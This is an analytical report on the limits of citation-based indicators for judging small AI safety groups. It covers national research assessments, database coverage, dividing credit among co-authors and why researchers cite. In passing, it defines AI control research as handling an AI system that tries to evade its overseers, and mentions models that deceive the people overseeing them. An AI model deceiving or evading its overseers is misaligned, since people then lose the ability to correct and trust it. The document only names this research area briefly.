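# Can Bibliometric Indicators Fairly Evaluate Small AI Safety Research Groups?

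## What bibliometric indicators are and who would use them on safety groups

A bibliometric indicator is a number computed from publication or citation records to describe research performance. Governments, universities and funders have used these indicators for decades to compare researchers, departments and institutions. AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has grown up partly outside this system of evaluation. A good deal of it comes from organisations of a few dozen people or fewer, which publish some of their work at conferences and some only on their own websites. Funders and prospective employees want to know which of these organisations do good work. They can use a citation database to compare them in minutes, but the comparison may not be fair.

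Research England, which distributes public research money to English universities, uses the wider term "research metrics" for "quantitative measurements designed to evaluate research outputs and their impacts". Wilsdon, who chaired the independent UK review published as *The Metric Tide* (2015), preferred "indicator" because data can be useful overall but still lack relevance to the particular thing being evaluated. The narrower term is better here because a citation count at best tends to rise with a paper's value and does not measure that value directly.

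### The basic indicators

The simplest indicator is the publication count, the number of papers a group published in a given period. The citation count is the number of times later works have cited those papers. For example, a group might have published 12 papers between 2024 and 2026, with 240 citations so far.

Raw citation counts favour older papers and crowded fields. Field normalization is meant to correct for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A 2024 conference paper with 30 citations scores 3 if the average 2024 conference paper in its field has 10, and 0.5 if the average is 60. A group's mean normalized citation score is the average of its papers' scores, and 1 is the world average. A group with three papers that score 3, 1 and 0.5 gets 1.5, which is well above average, mostly because of one paper.

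An indicator is size-dependent if it grows with the size of the group, and size-independent if it does not. Suppose we compare the twelve-paper group with a university lab that has 100 papers and 1,000 citations. The lab has more total citations (1,000 to 240), but the group has more citations per paper (20 to 10). A government can use total citations to estimate roughly how much cited research an institution produces, while citations per paper are closer to what a donor needs when choosing between a group of eight and a lab of forty.

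The main alternative to these indicators is expert review (also called peer review), in which specialists read the research and judge it. For example, three researchers might each read a group's four best papers and grade them. Expert review is slow, and reviewers disagree, but Wilsdon's review called it "the least worst form of academic governance we have" and concluded that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it.

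### Four national systems

Most of what we know about using indicators at scale comes from national assessment systems, in which a state regularly grades its research institutions, often to distribute money. Four of these systems cover a wide range of designs.

The United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF) relies on expert panels to assess universities in 34 subject areas. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), which became final on 11 November 2026, gives 55% of the weight to research outputs, 25% to case studies of impact and 20% to strategy, people and research environment. The results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year, and REF 2029 will first affect funding in the academic year 2030–31.

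Citation counts have played a supporting role in this. *Units of Assessment using metrics*, a tender document for the exercise after 2014, lists eleven subject areas, including computer science, in which the organisers expected to provide citation counts. Panels still rely mainly on reading, and the rules make some allowance for small units. A unit with fewer than 9.99 full-time-equivalent staff needs to submit only one impact case study. Under the output rules that REF 2029 (2025) revised in January 2026, a unit submits 2.5 outputs per full-time-equivalent researcher, so a unit of eight would submit 20, few enough for people to read. REF 2029 (2026), which announced the final rules, also confirmed that panels treat no format as better or worse than another, so a technical report can in principle earn the same grade as a journal article.

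Italy ties a lot of money to its research assessment, the *Valutazione della qualità della ricerca* (VQR). A national agency, ANVUR, coordinates the VQR, which covers research outputs, competitive projects, infrastructure and case studies of knowledge transfer, according to the University of Genoa's *VQR 2020–2024*. The University of Insubria's *VQR 2020–2024* (2026) reports that the latest round included almost 200,000 outputs and more than 75,000 researchers. The funding decree that followed sets aside €2.54 billion as a performance share (Ministero dell'università e della ricerca, *Criteri di ripartizione del Fondo per il finanziamento ordinario (FFO)*, 2026). Of that, 60% depends on VQR results and another 20% on the quality of recruitment, which is also judged from VQR data.

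The Italian system shows why it matters whether an indicator depends on size. Each university receives a quality score, R, and a second indicator, IRAS, which combines R with the institution's weight relative to the others. The University of Camerino's *VQR 2020-2024 Presentazione risultati* (2026) warns its staff that the performance money depends on IRAS. lavoce.info's *Il gattopardo all'università* reports a very precise relationship between the money a university gets through this channel and the number of academics it employs. Large universities arguably should get more, since they have larger fixed costs. But the funding table mostly reflects headcount, not quality, and a donor who ranked safety groups by total citations could easily mistake size for quality in the same way.

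Norway has two systems. The Research on Research Institute's *Norway* describes the first, subject evaluations in which international panels grade research groups roughly once a decade, with no direct effect on institutional funding. The second, which dates from 2004, allocates a small share of research funding by a formula that includes publication points. These points depend on the type of publication, the number of authors and the prestige of the journal. Since 2025 they have had no effect on university budgets, though universities must still report their publications. Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) explains that the points still affect funding for hospitals and for the "institute sector", meaning governmental and private institutions whose main task is research. Of the institutions covered by the four systems, those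 in this sector are the most similar to an independent safety group.

Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA) rated each discipline at each Australian university against international benchmarks in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018. The 2023 round did not go ahead, according to the Australian Research Council's *Research Evaluation*. The Council's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026) describes ERA as discontinued and its replacement as still in development. The government still allocates research block grants by a formula, set out in the Australian Department of Education's *Calculating research block grants*, that uses universities' research income and the number of students who complete research degrees.

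### Small safety groups beside university labs

In this report, a small safety group is an organisation or team of roughly 3 to 50 researchers whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. These groups do different kinds of work. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as completing long tasks without human help or deceiving the people who oversee them. Timaeus works on interpretability, which aims to understand what happens inside a neural network, and especially on how internal structure forms during training. The Alignment Research Center works on theory. MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months.

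The groups differ as much in what they produce as in what they study. For a group that tests AI models, the most useful work in a given year may be a report on a single model, which matters a great deal to the company deciding whether to release it but is out of date when the next model appears. A theory group can spend two years on one problem and have little to publish at the end. A fellowship programme produces papers, but it also trains researchers, whose later papers will carry another organisation's name.

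A university lab has a professor who leads it, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work, and funding that comes largely from competitive grants and the university itself. Universities judge labs by papers, grants and students. These reinforce each other because students need papers to get a degree and then a job, and the professor needs them to win the next grant. Almost everyone in the lab therefore has a personal reason to publish results in a form that citation databases record.

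That reason is weaker in a small safety group. Many of the staff are permanent, some are engineers with no academic career to protect, and the money often comes from a few philanthropic donors. The group may write a conference paper, but it may also write a technical report, release software, post its results on a forum or brief a government in private. Success might mean that a developer fixes a flaw before release, that a regulator adopts a test, or that other researchers drop an approach after the group shows it does not work. Not all of this leads to citations.

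The line between academic institutions and safety groups is blurred in places. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for instance, works on safety within the University of California, Berkeley. The distinction is still useful because the indicators in national systems were built around academic institutions. The REF accepts submissions only from higher education institutions, so a freestanding safety group could not enter it.

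### Who wants a comparison, and for what decision

Wilsdon's review traced the growth of research metrics to pressure to audit public spending, policymakers' demand for information about research quality, and competition between institutions for prestige, staff and money. The demand for metrics on small safety groups comes from a more mixed set of people. A philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has to decide which grants to renew. Governments choose which groups to fund and which to ask for advice or testing. An individual donor may have a few thousand dollars to give and one evening to decide, while a job seeker is choosing where to spend several years.

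A large funder can employ specialists to read the papers. Donors and job seekers mostly cannot, so they are the most tempted to rely on indicators and the least able to notice when the indicators mislead.

The organisations being evaluated sometimes want a ranking too. When the Australian Research Council proposed a replacement for ERA, its *Consultation Draft* (2025) said the new system would "not rank, score or rate institutions". Seven regional universities objected in the Regional Universities Network's *ARC Research Insights Capability* (2025), which asked for the return of "objective, ranked institutional research evaluations". This is plausibly because a less famous institution has more to gain from a published score than one with an established reputation. The same could be true of a new safety group that no major funder has heard of.

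Fairness depends on the decision the indicator is used for. In a hypothetical comparison, an AI evaluation group has eight researchers, twelve papers and a mean normalized citation score of 1.4. Its stability interval runs from 0.8 to 2.3, which is the range of scores an analyst gets by recomputing the mean on many random resamples of the twelve papers. A university lab in the same area scores 1.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.3.

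Suppose a funder has thirty applications but time to read only ten closely, and uses the score to help pick the ten. Fairness here means that groups of similar promise have a similar chance of a close reading. The score is rough, but a group that misses out can apply again next year, and the funder reads the work before paying for it. Now suppose someone publishes the scores as a league table. Readers will take the evaluator's higher rank as a real difference from the lab, although the lab's whole interval lies inside the evaluator's. A fair table would need far more precision than twelve papers can give. Finally, suppose the evaluator's main funder is deciding whether to close it down. The funder needs to know whether the work, including the reports that no database lists, is worth its cost, and the evaluator's rank relative to the lab hardly matters. The group should also have a chance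 to reply, because the team would be hard to put back together once the staff had left for other jobs.

A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the probability that an indicator puts two groups in the right order, *G* the gain from acting on a correct ordering, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting on the indicator beats ignoring it when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

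*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and loss are equal, as they might roughly be when a funder sorts applications for reading, any indicator that beats chance helps. If a mistaken closure does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* has to exceed 0.9. Nobody knows the harm and good exactly, but a funder can usually tell which of the two cases it is in.

National systems can keep *L* small by rule. The Italian decree keeps each university's combined 2026 allocation from its main funding lines between 0 and 5% above the 2025 level, so a university that the VQR misjudges loses some growth but keeps its budget. A small safety group has no such protection, and one lost renewal can take away most of its income. An indicator accurate enough for Italian universities may therefore be too inaccurate for a group of eight, even if its error rate is the same.

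People can test whether an indicator ranks groups by the value of their work, with an error small enough for the decision at hand. The test needs a judgement of value that does not rest on citations, since otherwise it would be circular. The obvious candidate is the opinion of experts who have read the work, though experts also make mistakes. Twenty groups form 190 possible pairs. If the indicator matched the experts' ordering in 133 of them, the agreement rate would be 70%, which is useful for deciding what to read first but well short of the 0.9 in the closure example. Even 70% would overstate the indicator's accuracy in many real decisions, because it averages over all pairs, including those in which one group is plainly stronger, while funders mostly struggle with the close ones.

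## Listing a group's work and dividing the credit

Every bibliometric indicator starts from a list of works. An analyst has to find out what a group produced and then decide how much credit to give it for each jointly written work. For a small group, a mistake in either step can change the result a great deal.

In 1985, Henk Moed and colleagues set a standard of 99% completeness for a small group's publication list. Lists for large institutions can be less complete. If a database misses 5% of a university's 4,000 papers, the 200 missing papers are probably much like the rest, so the averages hardly change. A list for a group with twelve papers must include all of them to meet the standard, because one omission lowers coverage to 92%. The missing paper may also be the group's most cited.

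Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to compare AI companies with universities for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. It lacked OpenAI's best-known paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, and instead held an earlier version under another title with no citations. The dataset gave OpenAI's generative AI research 17,709 citations, so the omission left out roughly two-fifths of the correct total. The researchers noticed it because the paper is famous, but probably nobody would notice a missing report from a group of eight.

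### What the databases hold

Evaluators have relied for decades on Web of Science and Scopus, the two subscription databases that index documents from a list of publications their staff select. Google Scholar is free, and its software crawls the web and indexes anything that looks academic. In *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) took 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 and checked in 2019 how many of the works citing them each database could find. In engineering and computer science, Google Scholar found 88% of the citations found by any of the databases compared, Scopus 61% and Web of Science 48%.

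These figures are several years old and describe computer science and engineering in general. They are still a useful guide, since a database normally finds a citation only if it includes the citing document. The gap is probably wider for AI safety, because the field relies heavily on preprints (papers posted publicly before or instead of peer review), which Scopus did not cover.

Google Scholar has broad coverage but no export function, so Martín-Martín and colleagues wrote their own software to collect the results and solved the site's anti-robot puzzles by hand. This process is tolerable for one group with twelve papers but tedious for a funder with thirty applicants.

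OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022, is easier to work with. It grew out of an academic database that Microsoft had shut down, and it takes much of its data from Crossref, a registry where publishers record their publications. *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025) puts the database's size at 271 million works in November 2025. Its coverage of reports is especially strong. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues, 2024), written with OpenAlex staff, counted 203,869 reports from 2013 to 2022 in OpenAlex and six in Scopus. Scopus would therefore list very little of the work of a safety group that mostly writes reports.

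Coverage of preprints is also good. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) matched 3,015,656 of 3,084,686 preprints to OpenAlex records, or nearly 98%. The preprints came from several servers, including arXiv, the main one for computer science, so a group that puts all its papers on arXiv should have little trouble with missing records. But only about 80% of the papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three leading machine-learning conferences, also have an arXiv version, according to figures for 2022 to 2024 in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026).

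OpenAlex does much worse with papers that an organisation publishes only on its own website. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in it and had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites. But some of Anthropic's best-known papers are on arXiv, which OpenAlex mostly covers, so OpenAlex probably held some of these papers but did not link them to Anthropic.

OpenAlex has a general problem with missing and wrong affiliations. Borrego and Urbano cite a 2024 study which found that more than 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of the information about authors' institutions. They also describe a record to which the database had added institutions from the paper's funding section and a South Korean pharmaceutical company with no apparent connection to the work. Safety groups often thank the same few philanthropic funders, so OpenAlex could easily make the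 same error and list a funder as an author's employer.

Borrego and Urbano also report a check on École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex retrieved 93% of the school's output, but 24% of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions. At the same error rates, a search for a safety group with twelve papers would return about eleven of them and three or four papers by other people. OpenAlex has a form for requesting corrections to author profiles, but Borrego and Urbano found a request from August 2025 still open at the end of November.

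Even a complete list of works can have an incomplete citation record. When an indexed paper cites a document that OpenAlex does not hold, OpenAlex drops the reference. Web of Science and Scopus keep such references as secondary entries, so an analyst may find more citations to a web-only report there, even though those databases hold fewer reports. Citations can also be missing when the citing paper has no DOI, the permanent identifier that many citation datasets use to link works. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)*, found about 60,000 open-access computer science conference and workshop papers without DOIs. Widely used datasets do not record the citations those papers make.

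A good deal of safety research appears first, and sometimes only, on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites. A 2022 collection of alignment research contained 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers and 372 full-length manuscripts from elsewhere. Many of the posts are short, so these counts are a poor measure of how much research each format contains, but an analyst who ignores posts will miss some of it. Google Scholar indexes forum posts erratically. When a user of another site, the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a search returned only about 48 posts from that forum, some under the wrong title. A commenter with experience in search engines suggested that the forum's pages lacked the hidden tags from which Google Scholar reads titles and authors. Many people also post under pseudonyms, which makes it hard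 to match a post to a group.

Groups can turn a good post into an arXiv paper, though this takes time and arXiv's moderators may reject it. They twice rejected Neel Nanda's analysis of how a small network learns modular arithmetic, the second time after Nanda had reformatted it as a conventional paper. Nanda and several co-authors later published a version of the work at ICLR. A database search before then would have missed the work, though it was already influential among interpretability researchers.

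| Database | Conference papers | Preprints | Reports and web-only papers | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, Scopus | Selected proceedings | Not in the main index | Almost none | None |
| OpenAlex | Most, with gaps in affiliations and references | Nearly all | Many reports, few website-only papers | No systematic coverage |
| Google Scholar | Most | Most | Those its crawler finds and recognises | A few |

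Groups that work on policy can also use Overton, a database of policy documents. It tracks 1,244 think-tank sources, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026). About 31% of the think-tank documents in it cite at least one scholarly work, and 38% cite another policy document. For a group that writes reports for governments, Overton may be a better place to look than any of the academic databases.

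### Lists built by hand

No database comes close to 99% coverage, so it makes sense to start with the group's own list of its work. An analyst can then check the databases for anything the group forgot.

In 2020, Riedel and Deibel tried to list the work of a large part of the field by building a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They aimed to include every conventional paper or report from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a focus on safety, and listed about 360. They added about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older papers, without trying to be complete. They drew on review articles, reading lists and the organisations' websites, and wrote to the organisations, almost all of which replied.

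Despite this effort, they could not fully trust the result. The number of technical papers fell in 2020, and they could not tell whether researchers had written less, had moved to blog posts, or had written papers that the database missed. They thought the managers of the organisations concerned could not list some recent papers because they did not yet know about them. Riedel and Deibel therefore told readers to trust the 2020 figures even less than those for earlier years. This makes it hard to evaluate a group that started two years ago, because all its work is recent and a list is most likely to miss recent work.

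Publication dates can also misrepresent when a group did its work. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date when a journal or conference published it. This moved one paper that had been available since 2017 to 2020. A group could therefore appear to have had a productive year because a journal finally published its older work. For small groups, it is better to record both dates and treat the preprint and the published version as one work.

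They also warned that counting papers or citations has "massive" drawbacks, and they left blog posts out of their own counts because they could not cover them consistently. Leaving them out was defensible in a survey of the field, but a funder deciding on a single grant has a much shorter list to compile and so has less reason to leave anything out.

### What conferences let through

Another way to get a complete list is to pick a few venues and include everything in them. A tracker published in 2026 did this for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its creators used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the main conferences from 2019 up to ICML 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labeled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

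Readers can tell what such a list leaves out, and every paper on it has passed peer review at a conference that rejects most submissions. But it covers some kinds of safety research far better than others. It includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, which aims to make models behave as people intend. It has only 9 on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers. Another 5 are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study that flaw.

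The classifier gave each paper a single topic, so it probably counted some work on control as monitoring (53 papers) or scalable oversight (164). But even if the true number of control papers were five times higher, there would still be more than fourteen interpretability papers for each one. Control is also a young topic, with few papers before 2024. Reviewers may also reject control papers, or researchers may rarely submit them because a blog post reaches their intended readers within a day. These explanations have very different implications for the quality of the work, and a list of accepted papers is not enough to distinguish them.

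Filtering by the conferences therefore selects for topic as well as quality. This has little effect when a funder compares two interpretability groups, since both can expect their best work to be on the list. But a university interpretability lab and Redwood Research, a small organisation best known for its work on control, would have very different paper counts even if their work were equally good.

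The tracker's creators also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for ties to safety organisations and their funders. They confirmed a tie for about 600, and estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Roughly three-quarters of the safety papers at these conferences therefore come from people with no visible connection to the dedicated organisations. Many of these people work in universities, so comparing a small safety group with a university lab only on these conferences favours the university lab. The creators say that the tracker undercounts workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that it describes how safety fits into AI research more broadly, not the safety field as a whole.

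### Work that stays private

Some research is missing from every list because the group chose not to release it. The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on the theory of AI alignment. MIRI announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

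MIRI gave several reasons for the policy. A better theoretical understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it is hard to predict which ideas would do so. MIRI's researchers said they could think more freely when they did not have to worry about this. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders would benefit much. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with other researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

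A count of MIRI's publications after 2018 would reflect its policy of withholding research by default, however the research was going. The hidden research was not necessarily good, since a group with no results could adopt the same policy and give the same reasons. An evaluator should record such work as "unknown" and, if they need to know more, ask to see some of it.

Companies also hold back research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules were meant to keep a competitive advantage and included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).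 DeepMind is not a small safety group, but small groups write papers with its staff, so a delay at the company could leave a gap in their records too.

The UK's REF 2029 accepts confidential reports, which a university produced for a company, government body or other sponsor and did not publish because they were sensitive. The sponsor has to give permission, and everyone involved in the assessment signs a confidentiality agreement. A university can name panel members who it thinks have a conflict of interest. The REF leaves the report out of the published list of submissions and destroys its copy once the assessors no longer need it.

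If this rule applied to safety groups, a private report to an AI developer about a dangerous flaw in its model could count, but MIRI's internal notes could not, because MIRI never delivered them to an outside body. A funder could use the procedure on a small scale by asking each group for its two best unpublished reports and having two specialists read them in confidence. Finding the specialists would be the hard part, since many people who could judge the reports work for competing groups or for the companies the reports concern.

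Universities can also submit a wide range of public work to the REF, including software, datasets, policy summaries and many types of report, as well as papers and books. However, the REF's definition of research excludes "routine testing", but not the development of new analytical techniques. This distinction would be hard to apply to groups that test AI models. A new method for measuring whether a model can deceive its overseers would clearly qualify, but a report that applies an existing method to a new model might not, even though a developer may value the report more.

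### Dividing the credit

Once the list is ready, an analyst has to assign each work to one or more groups, and the rule for doing so can change the ranking. When the 2026 conference tracker credited each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it, MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it credited the same papers to every organisation with an author on them, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

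Neither ranking is wrong, but both depend on details that a casual reader would miss. In the ranking by lead organisation, a company got credit for a paper only if its own authors had led the work, while a fellowship programme such as MATS could get credit because of a line in the acknowledgements. The classifier also applied a looser standard to non-corporate organisations, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. Only six papers separate first and third place, so decisions like these could easily determine the order.

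Work done in fellowship programmes is difficult to credit under any rule. A doctoral student might spend three months at MATS with a mentor from Google DeepMind and publish the results the following year. The student will probably list their university as their affiliation, and the mentor will list Google DeepMind. MATS, which brought them together and paid for the student's time, may appear only in the acknowledgements, in which case a database that assigns credit by affiliation will give it none.

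In *What holds AI safety together?*, social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship in 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which they chose by hand. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the individual institutions with the most papers, but universities were the best connected. Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of all authors, but over 60% of the quarter who most often linked otherwise separate parts of the network.

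A commenter replied that 200 papers was a small sample, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The commenter added that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities looked so central. The students agreed this was possible, because fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, and planned to check how common it was. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the universities' apparent importance comes from work that a non-profit organised.

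The table applies five rules to a hypothetical paper with five authors: three doctoral students from one university who did the work as MATS fellows, a mentor at Google DeepMind, and an engineer at a small safety group. The paper mentions MATS only in its acknowledgements.

| Rule | University | Google DeepMind | Small safety group | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
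| Equal shares for every affiliation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Equal shares, including acknowledged programmes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shares in proportion to authors | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All credit to the host organisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Riedel and Deibel divided each paper and its citations equally among the safety organisations linked to it. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author gave it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged its funding. They knew that some organisations deserved more credit than others, but had no practical way to find out which. They also advised particular care with four organisations that support research in unusual ways, including MIRI and AI Safety Camp, a programme in which participants work on projects together.

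Sharing credit in proportion to authors is the most common form of fractional counting. If a group has *k* papers, and paper *i* has *n*ᵢ authors of whom *a*ᵢ belong to the group, the group's fractional paper count is

*P* = *a*₁/*n*₁ + *a*₂/*n*₂ + … + *a*ₖ/*n*ₖ.

Suppose a group has all three authors on one paper, two of four on another and one of ten on a third. The group's fractional count is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 papers, while full counting would give it 3. To get fractional citations, an analyst multiplies each share by that paper's citations and adds the results. An author with two affiliations can count as half an author for each.

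With this method, the shares in a paper always add up to one, so groups cannot multiply credit by adding names. This safeguard has become more important as author lists have grown. *Bibliometric performance and uncertainty in heterogeneous research groups*, which covers 86,351 publications by 1,286 researchers, mostly in Italian engineering, reports a steady rise in the number of authors per article.

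Fractional counting can also change comparisons between sectors. Strauss and colleagues began with 795 safety and reliability papers from six leading American universities and 383 from five AI companies. After they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the universities had 438 papers and the companies had 255. The universities' lead shrank from about 2.1 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 because a larger share of their credit went to co-authors elsewhere.

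Strauss and colleagues assigned each author only one affiliation, giving priority to the eleven institutions in their study. A researcher with posts at both Stanford and a small safety group would have counted entirely for Stanford. This made sense for their purpose, but reusing such data to evaluate small groups will undercount those groups' work.

Fractional counting also gives every author an equal share of the credit. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, so a group whose member is the first of ten authors gets a tenth of the credit for perhaps half the effort. An analyst with only a dozen papers to assess can ask the group who did what.

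REF 2029 counts a co-authored output as one full output however many authors it has, and several universities can submit the same one. Joining more papers does not let a unit submit more outputs, because the REF fixes the number in advance according to the unit's size. A ranking by total papers has no such limit, so full counting there rewards groups for being on as many papers as possible.

The REF is stricter about who belongs to an institution. A university can generally submit a work only if at least one author was employed there for at least a fifth of full-time hours, over at least twelve continuous months, in a role that involved research. Works written only by visiting staff or research students do not qualify. By this standard a three-month fellowship programme would have almost no output, because its fellows do not stay long enough and its mentors are employed elsewhere. A university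 lab would lose papers that its doctoral students wrote alone but keep those they wrote with their professor.

The best rule depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Author shares are a reasonable default for comparing an ordinary research group with a university lab. A donor evaluating a fellowship programme mostly wants to know whether the papers would exist without it, and affiliations are very little help with that. When two groups are close, the analyst should try at least two rules. If the order changes, the difference between the groups is smaller than the uncertainty about who did the work.

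### Output per researcher and per dollar

Fractional counting still favours large groups. To compare groups of different sizes, an analyst can divide the fractional count *P* by the average number of full-time-equivalent researchers, *S*, and by the number of years, *T*:

output per researcher per year = *P* / (*S* × *T*).

Deciding who counts as a researcher is harder than applying the formula. A university lab might have a professor, four postdoctoral researchers and ten doctoral students, and a fractional count of 30 over three years. If *S* includes all fifteen people, the lab produces 0.67 papers per researcher per year. If it includes only the five employees, the figure is 2. An analyst who took staff numbers from the university's website could easily use the smaller group by mistake and make the lab look three times as productive as it is. In a safety group, the difficult cases are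 engineers, who may build the software behind every paper but not appear as authors, and managers who spend a day a week on research.

A measure of papers per researcher should include the time of everyone whose papers it counts. If an analyst credits MATS with its fellows' papers, the analyst should also count the fellows' time and their mentors' hours. Sixty fellows who each stay for three months contribute fifteen researcher-years. Leaving them out would make the programme look much more productive than it is, while counting them as sixty full-time researchers would overstate their time fourfold and make the programme look less productive than it is.

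Growth also distorts the figure. A paper that appears this year reflects work from last year or earlier, so a group that has just grown from four researchers to twelve will seem to have become less productive. An analyst can reduce the problem by using the group's average staff size during the period when it did the work, but for a group that is only two years old, there may be no sensible period to use.

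Dividing by budget seems closer to what a donor wants to know, but budgets are even harder to compare than staff. A freestanding safety group usually pays for everything itself, including salaries, rent, accountants and computing. A university lab's grants may leave out the professor's salary, the building and part of the students' support. Suppose the lab in the example spends $1 million a year from grants and the university contributes another $1.5 million in kind. Its 30 papers then cost $100,000 each by the grant figures and $250,000 each in full. A safety group that borrows an office or gets free computing from an AI company will also look cheaper than it is.

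## What citation counts and the h-index record

After listing a group's papers and choosing a rule for dividing the credit, an analyst usually counts citations. Each citation records an author's decision to mention an earlier work. Authors do this for many reasons, but a simple count gives every citation equal weight.

### Why researchers cite

The two traditional theories of citation disagree about why authors cite. According to the sociologist Robert Merton, authors cite the work they have built on to give credit. Social constructivists think that authors also cite to persuade, because citing a respected paper makes a claim look more credible. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies and found many scientific and non-scientific reasons for citing. They concluded that only a small percentage of citations are influential.

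Suppose a safety group publishes a new method for detecting deception in AI models. One later paper uses the method. Another cites the group's paper alongside nine others in its opening paragraph to show that the topic is active. A third argues that the method does not work, and a fourth cites it because other recent papers on deception do. The group gains four citations, but only one of the four papers builds on its work.

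*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) reports estimates that up to 50% of citations are perfunctory, meaning the citing paper would have been much the same without them, and up to 40% are meant to persuade. Estimates of criticism vary even more. In one study that Tahamtan and Bornmann reviewed, 3.4% of the passages citing a particular paper were critical. In another, criticism accounted for 30% of a sample from engineering journals.

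Asking authors is probably the best way to find out whether a paper influenced them. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents rated each reference from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2.

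A citation count comes closest to measuring attention, meaning whether other researchers noticed a paper. It is weaker evidence of influence, meaning whether the paper changed what they did, since around half of citations reflect little or no influence. It is weaker still as evidence that the work was sound and original, because flawed papers can attract attention while sound ones go unread. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the database of safety research described earlier, thought citations at best measured how much people discussed a paper, and compared this to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important.

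### The case for counting citations anyway

Citations are hard to fake in large numbers. A group that wanted a hundred undeserved citations would have to write many papers itself or persuade dozens of other authors to add bad references. References are also public, and *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) describes Nicolaisen's theory that authors would not usually risk their reputation on weak or dishonest ones.

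That risk clearly does not make authors careful, since Bornmann and Leibel report that most studies find 10% to 20% of citations inaccurate in some way. But careless errors are a smaller problem for an evaluator than fraud, because they are less likely to favour one group consistently.

Citations also combine the choices of many readers. If a paper has 200 citations, perhaps 150 separate teams have cited it, many of whom know the subject well. Even if half of them barely read it, that is still many more informed readers than a funder would reach by asking three experts.

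These choices are not independent, which weakens the argument. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how researchers with too much to read use citation counts to decide what to read next, so papers that are already popular get more readers and more citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested part of this in their survey by showing only some authors the citation counts of the papers they were rating. Authors who saw the counts gave lower ratings to papers in the bottom half of their field.

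The same survey also offers some support for using citations. A reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of being a major influence on the paper that cited it, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations. At those rates, 1,000 citations spread across 1,000 papers would include 62 major influences, while 1,000 citations to a single paper would include 156. Raw counts therefore understate how much more influence famous papers have, though part of that influence comes from being famous.

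Finally, citations agree with expert opinion to some extent. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citations with the REF grades of 87,739 journal articles and found a positive correlation in all 34 subject areas, although it was close to zero in some.

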